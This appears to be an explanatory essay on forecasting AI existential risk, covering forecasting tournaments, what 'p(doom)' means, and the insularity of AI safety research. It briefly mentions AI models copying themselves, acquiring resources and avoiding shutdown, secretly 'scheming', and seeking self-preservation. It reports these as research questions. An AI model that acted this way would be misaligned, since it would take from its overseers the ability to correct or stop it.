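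The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, this time only on AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI spent eight weeks reading and holding discussions online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. At the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

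The organisers also asked both groups to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. By the rules of probability, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if it didn't happen. They therefore expected to learn very little from the question, though they agreed that a positive finding would be alarming.

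A typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and the institute calculated that one of the top cruxes could be expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points.

### Why neither side moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of movement in forecasts "would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents". They find it less puzzling if people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, on questions where no one would ever check their answers and embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

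The overestimate suggests a bias, though it could also come from spending time mostly with people who share one's fears. The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weaker evidence of bias. Someone who believes AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should expect the next few years to look fairly normal, so honest reasoning would produce much the same forecasts.

Different priors can explain much of the disagreement without anyone being irrational. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe would move one person from 25% to 77% but another from 0.1% to only 1%, widening the gap between them. The second person would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach 50%.

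The follow-up project found signs of such a difference. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. This is the old problem of which cases to count, and the history of technology doesn't settle it. The worried participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

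In the tournament, people who gave high figures for AI tended to do the same for nuclear war and biological threats, which suggests a general belief about how fragile civilisation is. Karger points out that the risks may be connected, since advanced AI could make biological weapons easier to build. But priors hardly mattered where good records exist. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004% by 2100.

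How participants were chosen probably affected the groups' initial forecasts. The experts were volunteers, and according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. For the follow-up, effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the worried experts.

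Selection also worked in the other direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the risks were negligible, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the problem. Karger also found that the experts' answers were similar to those in earlier surveys, including ones that recruited people differently. The way people joined can't explain why they didn't change their minds during the tournament, although half of the experts dropped out before the end and might have changed their minds had they stayed.

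Weak incentives are harder to rule out. The people best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts in the top fifth for this skill, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. This would matter if the skill also made people better at long-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether it does, and the top fifth was five people. Superforecasters scored well mostly because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may just know their friends' opinions. The follow-up project showed that more time and better conversation were not enough to produce agreement, but it couldn't penalize anyone for a wrong forecast about 2100.

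The experts' failure to converge seems to have come more from a shortage of evidence that would separate the two views than from a lack of effort. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years, so most events would fit both views equally well. In the follow-up, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about when AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the worried group giving a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the worried group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

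In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disagreed about present facts. The guests differed mostly over forecasts and causal claims, such as whether people could recover from a failure.

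Outside AI, too, such exchanges often fail to change people's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said their beliefs had changed, 24% said their beliefs had not changed, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

### How the forecasts have turned out

ChatGPT appeared a month after the tournament ended. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. On AI, both groups had expected too little, and the superforecasters had been further out:

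| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each result, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. This exaggerates their advantage because the results are not independent, as with the three friends who had all read the same article. All four reflect language models improving faster than people expected.

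Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

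As evidence about AI has accumulated, the superforecasters have moved towards the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a newer panel, which rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. Assuming human-level AI arrives this century, the superforecasters by then expected it slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median of 2047 compared with 2050.

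Even these revised forecasts soon looked slow. The panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with the same reliability. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among members of the public. The public's average rating of AI's likely impact rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier rating.

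People who worry about AI have also changed their minds about when human-level AI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that during 2025 Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved their forecasts later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

The experts' record on AI progress is a reason to trust them more about when powerful systems will arrive, which was Carlsmith's first premise. It is a weaker reason to trust them about extinction, because his later premises concerned whether people can control such systems and would recover from an early disaster, and a mathematics benchmark provides little evidence about either.

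In the tournament's closing questionnaire, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. On that assumption, the experts' median was still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without it. By this rough measure, most of the disagreement was about how dangerous the technology would be once it existed.

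The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so one can't use track records to choose between 0.38% and 3%. These results don't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to predicting extinction.

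More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that will be further evidence that the experts understood the pace of progress better. Humanity's survival until 2030 would be almost no evidence about which group judged the risk of extinction better, because both thought survival nearly certain. It would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002. Reaching 2050 without an AI catastrophe would favour them by about 1.04.

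## "P(doom)" as a personal probability in public debate

"P(doom)" is informal shorthand for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and people ask one another, "What's your p(doom)?" The P stands for probability, but "doom" has no agreed definition. By contrast, the organisers of the 2022 tournament, which covered the same subject, spent about six months defining their questions.

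### From a forum comment to an interview question

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the phrase "p(doom)", in a LessWrong comment in May 2009. In 2010 he wrote that anyone who wanted to know p(doom) should be wary of asking an organisation that raised money to prevent doom, by which he meant Yudkowsky's institute. The phrase then seems to have disappeared from public writing until late 2021, when the AI researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion with MIRI. Yudkowsky wants people to stop using the phrase, which many assume he coined.

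The term "P(doom)" spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about the technology. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, and Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said about 15%. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for his P(doom).

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views, and that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. Some thought Hubinger had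 blundered, while others suspected him of marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios pointed out that such figures were not new. Hinton had said 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

### One figure, several meanings

In May 2023 The Independent ran a headline saying that a creator of ChatGPT saw a 50% chance of AI ending in "doom". This was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who had published more careful estimates. He gave a probability of about 50% to humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% to human extinction.

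The same beliefs can produce very different values of P(doom). Suppose a researcher says "20%", meaning the chance that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it. She thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will build it by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2036. She expects any loss of control to happen soon after it is built, whenever that is, and to kill everyone in half of cases. She also thinks governments are equally likely to act firmly, which would cut the risk of losing control to 10%, or to do little, which would raise it to 30%.

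| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will people lose control, if they build superintelligence? | 20% |
| Will they lose control by 2100? | 16% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 8% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2036? | 2.5% |
| Will people lose control, if they build it and governments do little? | 30% |
| Will people lose control, if they build it and governments act firmly? | 10% |

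She could truthfully give any of these as her p(doom). Some people also include other causes of disaster in theirs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with only about three percentage points coming from AI.

Assumptions about how people will respond are especially easy to miss. Pichai told Fridman that the underlying risk was pretty high, but that he had faith in humanity to rise to meet it. An estimate that is low because it assumes people will respond is not an argument for doing less about the danger, and neither is Carlsmith's 5%.

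A person's P(doom) can also reflect other people's opinions. Hinton said in 2024 that his own view of the arguments would put the risk above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10% to 20% because other experts disagreed. Adjusting like this is reasonable when deciding what to do, but if a journalist averages the figures of experts who have adjusted towards one another, some opinions count more than once, as with the three friends who had read the same article.

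### How people hear a percentage

The online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* describes the figure as a subjective probability, not a frequency. But most percentages people meet in daily life are based on frequencies, and even those are often confusing. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on about 30% of days like tomorrow. A majority chose this answer only in New York. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time.

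The wording of a probability can change how people act on it. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from hospital. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge him, but only 21% refused when told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The first wording probably made the clinicians picture violent people. Nobody can honestly present AI risk as a frequency like this, because there is no group of similar civilisations to count.

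Listeners may compare a p(doom) estimate with more familiar risks. Axios observed that a researcher may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. It imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

This comparison is fairer than it might seem. Suppose that one flight in ten crashes because of random engine failures, or that engineers are instead 10% sure that a new model has a flaw that will bring down every plane. A passenger on the first flight has a 10% chance of dying in either case, so the engineers' uncertainty is no reason to feel safer. The cases differ because engineers can look for a design flaw before anyone flies and ground the fleet if they find one. A 10% risk that comes from ignorance can therefore be a stronger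 reason to wait and investigate, if the investigation is likely to find the answer.

Who gives the number also matters. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his response to Hubinger *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger had meant to warn people, but he works for one of the companies developing the technology. If a builder says his new tower has a 10% chance of falling on the neighbours, they will want to know why he is still building it rather than treat him as a neutral forecaster.

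### Numbers, words and trust

Climate scientists have for years had to choose between numbers and words to express probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its verbal terms fixed meanings. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and "unlikely" means no more than 33%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, tested how people in 24 countries understood sentences containing these terms. Readers gave probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, underestimating likely events and overestimating unlikely ones. Their answers were more accurate when the numerical range appeared beside each term. If this result holds for AI, someone who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may leave listeners with a higher estimate than if they had said 10%.

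Another worry is that people will stop trusting experts who admit to being unsure. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Some participants read only a figure, on a subject such as migration, while others also read a statement of uncertainty about it. The statement made the figure seem less certain, but trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range.

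The climate study probably applies to AI better than the trust experiments do, because it measured whether readers understood the probability the writer had in mind. The trust experiments mostly concerned quantities that somebody had tried to measure. Readers may accept a margin of error on a migration figure but dismiss a range of 5% to 50% for AI catastrophe, which reflects disagreement about how to estimate the risk at all.

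### What AI researchers say

According to Scientific American, headlines in early 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from the AI Impacts survey, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They had invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and about 15% took part.

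To see how much the wording mattered, the organisers randomly gave each participant one of three questions about extinction. Everyone also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines had come to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Event | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
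| People's inability to control advanced AI causes this | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause this within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the disaster, so by the rules of probability the second event can't be more likely than the first. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Respondents may have pictured a particular story, and a vivid story can seem more probable than a general description that includes it. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than humans by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every job better only by 2116.

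The choice of average matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first question in the table, more than three times the median. A minority of high answers can raise the mean this far above the median. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. A speaker can therefore accurately quote either the mean to alarm an audience or the median to reassure it.

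Kestin and Soares asked people attending a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026 almost the same question, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Even before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The added assumption may have raised the figure, but the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so one can't tell by how much.

Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95% of those who started answering finished. The median answer was also 5% among participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the AI safety community did not produce the result by filling in the survey in large numbers, but it also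 means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

People may also write "5%" when they mean something far smaller, as some members of the public possibly did in the tournament organisers' survey. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who thought the risk was one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%. It concedes that the questions don't make clear how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to disempowerment, a distinction missing from the headlines about AI "wiping out" humanity.

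Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, even though they had come to expect human-level machines 13 years sooner. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a smaller group of 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind such estimates and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The survey can't establish whether learning the arguments makes people more worried or whether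 people who already find the subject unconvincing read less about it.

### Whether to stop using the phrase

The post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread from X in which Yudkowsky objects to the use of p(doom). He complains that people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI works, and that most people have never had the calibration training needed to give a meaningful answer. He thinks people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign", to show what kind of person they are. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction.

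Other members of the community worry about how outsiders react to the term. People who already find the idea of AI catastrophe strange may dismiss it along with the strange language used to describe it. Opponents call the number made up, and the conversation turns into an argument about the philosophy of probability. "P(doom)" also makes it easy to lump everyone who uses it together as "doomers", so that one person's bad argument discredits them all. These critics point out that campaigners on climate change and nuclear war mostly left numerical estimates to academics. They recommend ordinary language, such as saying that companies are gambling with people's lives.

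Defenders of numbers reply that ordinary language lets people hide what they think. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. By contrast, when Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, one said more than 90% and the other less than 0.1%, which explained much of their disagreement over policy.

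Some people who replied to Yudkowsky also thought his own question was unclear, because it doesn't specify whose policy he means or how low the risk must be before a policy counts as preventing extinction. The post's author suggests keeping numbers but giving a range, and separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present methods from the overall risk.

Giving a number makes a speaker accountable, mainly because people can compare it with the speaker's other statements and actions. An executive who has put the risk at 25% will find it harder to explain why the work should continue than one who has only called it "serious". The number's accuracy is harder to judge, since humanity's survival for a few more years would be little evidence of whose estimate was better.

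It is less clear whether numbers help a warning reach people. Coxon's post used almost exactly the language that the critics recommend, and it spread very widely. According to Axios, the warning became "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger backed it. Hubinger gave a number, which CBS News put in its headline, but he also held a senior position at Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill all humans". Any of these could explain the attention he received.

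## A research field that publishes on its own forums

People who can't assess a P(doom) estimate for themselves may want to know whether anyone outside the speaker's circle has checked the reasoning behind it. In most sciences, universities and journals help them find out. AI safety researchers built many of their institutions outside academia and have published much of their work on LessWrong and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

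### Training, money and somewhere to publish

For a long time few academics took an interest in AI safety. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that most of them thought the field "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Exceptions included Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016.

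The researchers who did care about the subject needed somewhere to discuss it. The AI Alignment Forum launched in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*, and replaced an earlier forum from about 2015. Its founders wanted leading researchers to exchange new ideas there and newcomers to learn from them. Anyone can post on LessWrong, but new members of the Alignment Forum must first earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good research on LessWrong. The moderators say a job in the field is not enough.

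Training programmes developed alongside the forums. The best known, MATS, pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors, and its applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Government research agencies had little interest in this kind of work, so most organisations turned to donors who were worried about AI, many of them effective altruists. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article on the field's insularity.

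When a few donors pay for most of a field, their tastes can shape what its researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, believes this has happened with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. He calls the recent enthusiasm for it misguided and attributes that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them.

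Prizes attracted more arguments. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved them far enough. It put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming human-level AI arrived by 2070. An entrant could win by lowering this to 7% or raising it to 35%. Raising it to 35% required a likelihood ratio of only about 3. The fund invited entrants to post their work on the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum or LessWrong. It closed when FTX went bankrupt later that year.

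Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that these institutions reinforce one another. Their study examines four "sites" where the community produces and spreads its ideas: its forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a university group, join the forums and then take a job building language models, and still get most of their ideas about safety from the same people.

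The study is good evidence of how the ideas spread, but a community could spread false ideas the same way. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their work can't show that this one is unusually closed.

### The case for forums

People who publish this way usually say they do it because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to wait for a conference. Machine learning researchers in general now post papers online before review, and many distrust the reviews. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and ICML, a major conference, has publicly condemned those who have ChatGPT do their reviewing.

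Forum discussion is also open to everyone. In a 2023 post, *Publish or perish*, Krueger urged safety researchers to write for academic venues. One reader, who had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, replied that forum posts are discussed in public and much sooner than journal articles, which experts discuss in private. Another reader thought that preparing papers for machine learning conferences could halve the other useful work some people did, or worse if it affected which problems they chose.

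Krueger had also heard weaker reasons. Some researchers told him they didn't know how to write such papers, or that nobody wanted to. Others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. This last reason should worry them, because if all their colleagues share a mistake, only an outsider is likely to point it out.

AI companies were not a neutral alternative either. One former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching research papers for anything unflattering. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A researcher who works at an independent charity and posts on a forum avoids this kind of interference.

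The main weakness of forum review is that it depends on who happens to be interested. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed publication, write that a few forum papers receive deep scrutiny, but only the most popular reliably do. Universities treat this reviewing as informal, so experts get little credit for the time they spend on it. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a paper's praise comes from specialists who have checked it or just from enthusiasts.

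### Complaints from inside the field

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked whether the community had made any big mistakes, nine said that it relied too much on abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and eight said that it was too insular.

Jamie Bernardi gave an example of abstract argument going wrong. Early writers imagined an AI system that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, updating its beliefs and pursuing a fixed goal, much like Jaynes's robot. Today's systems get most of their abilities from enormous amounts of training data. Bernardi suggested that if one of them seeks power, it may have learned to do so from people. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, pointing out that they had no capable models to experiment on.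 He thought the best work had since become empirical.

The people who complained of insularity were concerned about different groups of outsiders. Two wanted better relations with AI ethics, whose researchers study present harms such as discrimination, and two wanted more contact with universities. Another two thought that the field's many computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield objected that they treat "human values" as a list that everyone shares, whereas social scientists see norms as something people continually work out among themselves. Two more thought that jargon such as "p(doom)" and "HPMOR", short for Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, put newcomers off and made the community sound like a cult.

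Four people said that members thought too little for themselves and deferred to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Alex Turner called this "hero worship". Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people deferred without realising it.

McLean warns readers to treat the results with caution. The sample was small, and everyone in it took existential risk seriously to some extent. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but none of its staff were available to reply. Still, people usually have reasons to speak well of their own field, so their criticism of it is stronger evidence than the same criticism from a rival.

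The interviews and the article in Transformer are also less independent than they seem as evidence that the field is a small circle. Krueger speaks in both, and so does Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, the research organisation that published McLean's interviews.

### Ten witnesses with one argument

Suppose ten researchers warn that AI is dangerous, and each is three times as likely to give this warning if it is true than if it is false. If they reached their opinions independently, a listener should multiply the ten likelihood ratios, which gives 59,049 to 1. A listener who started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would end at about 98%. But if nine are repeating an argument they got from the tenth, the ratio is only 3 to 1, and the same listener should end at about 0.3%.

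Even a slight suspicion that the researchers are repeating one another can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose each has a 60% chance of giving the warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not, and the listener thinks there is a 1% chance that all ten are relying on one person's judgement. Even if the danger were real, ten independent researchers would all give the warning only 0.6% of the time. Complete agreement is therefore a sign that they may have copied one another, and the combined ratio falls from 59,049 to 1 to about 6 to 1. A community whose members socialise, work and sometimes live together will find it hard to bring the listener's suspicion below 1%.

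Disagreement within the field can therefore make its warnings more convincing. McLean found the experts more divided than an outsider might expect. Seven accepted the usual story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual loss of human control. People who reach a similar conclusion for different reasons provide more independent evidence for it, though some of them may have settled on the conclusion before finding their reasons.

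Agreement is also stronger evidence when people have checked an argument than when they have only repeated it. If ten mathematicians each go through the same proof, they all rely on one argument, but each has a chance to find a mistake, so even the tenth reading adds some evidence. People on the forums probably do a good deal of this checking, but outsiders can't easily see it and may reasonably count the whole community as one or two independent sources.

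The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Machine learning professors who dismiss the risk often had similar training and heard the same dismissals from colleagues, so a hundred of them may also amount to only a few independent opinions.

### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword, and mapped which authors had written together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two safety specialists or two ethics specialists.

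Their figures imply that about 47 of every 100 collaborations between specialists were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 across the two. If the specialists had chosen partners at random, roughly half of the collaborations would have been across the two fields. However, the calculation seems to leave out people whose papers covered both subjects, who made up 51% of authors with at least two papers. The two fields look less separate when these people are taken into account.

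Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a pattern found in any research network, where a few people write with a great many others.

A lot of safety research passes through ordinary peer review, since 2,874 of the conference papers in the data were purely about safety. Because the data cover only conference papers, they can't show how isolated LessWrong's contributors are.

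Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found a broad academic literature as well. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, gathered by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a system less accurate. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction will drive away researchers who work on these problems and give the public too narrow a picture.

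Their review usefully corrects the idea that a few forums make up the whole field. But making an image classifier work on blurred photographs does not test the argument that a superintelligent system would seize power. Peer review of the classifier work therefore adds almost no credibility to that argument, even though both count as "AI safety".

The double meaning causes trouble in politics too. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill. The blueprint counted discrimination by automated systems as a safety problem, while the bill concentrated on mass casualties and very costly disasters. An AI model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang sees some benefit in the vagueness, which lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition, but it also means that a politician who promises "AI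 safety" may have promised very little to the people who asked for it.

### Independent checks

In the July 2026 paper *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined whether ten alignment papers referred to any outside check on their central claims. He looked for independent replications, outside audits, and external teams' attempts to break the system. None of the papers referred to one. Nine included a substantial discussion of limitations, and four reported results for worst cases or deliberate attacks.

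Ten papers are too few to show how common the practice is. If one in ten papers cited an independent check, a sample of ten would include no such paper about 35% of the time. If one in three did, this would happen less than 2% of the time. Navaie also judged all the papers himself. He has registered a plan for a larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second person to score them.

A new paper can seldom cite a replication of its own result, because nobody else has had time to attempt one. Searching later papers for replications would be more informative. A matching sample of ordinary machine learning papers would also help, since their results may be replicated no more often.

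Outside checks are most valuable when researchers strongly expect a particular result. Transformer quotes a group of scientists who made this point about research on "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compared this research to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. They noted that much of the scheming research came from a small set of overlapping authors who already thought very powerful AI might arrive soon. The critics wanted more careful experiments because they took the danger seriously.

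A closed field can also waste effort. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering methods academics had already published.

### Whether knowledge makes experts worried

The least worried experts in the survey also knew the least about AI safety, and Field suggested that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, AI safety researchers are losing allies through their isolation, and clearer explanations would win over many experts. But better explanations would change few minds if the pattern exists because people who are already worried are the ones who read about the subject.

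Field found a fairly weak correlation (−0.23) between experts' familiarity with instrumental convergence and their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Some comparisons look more striking. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

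A few safety researchers could have produced much of this pattern. They made up about 9% of respondents, and their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 1.3 across all respondents. The gap between the two groups would then create a correlation of about −0.23 even if knowledge made no difference to anybody else. These familiarity figures are assumptions, but they show why the calculation is worth repeating without the safety researchers.

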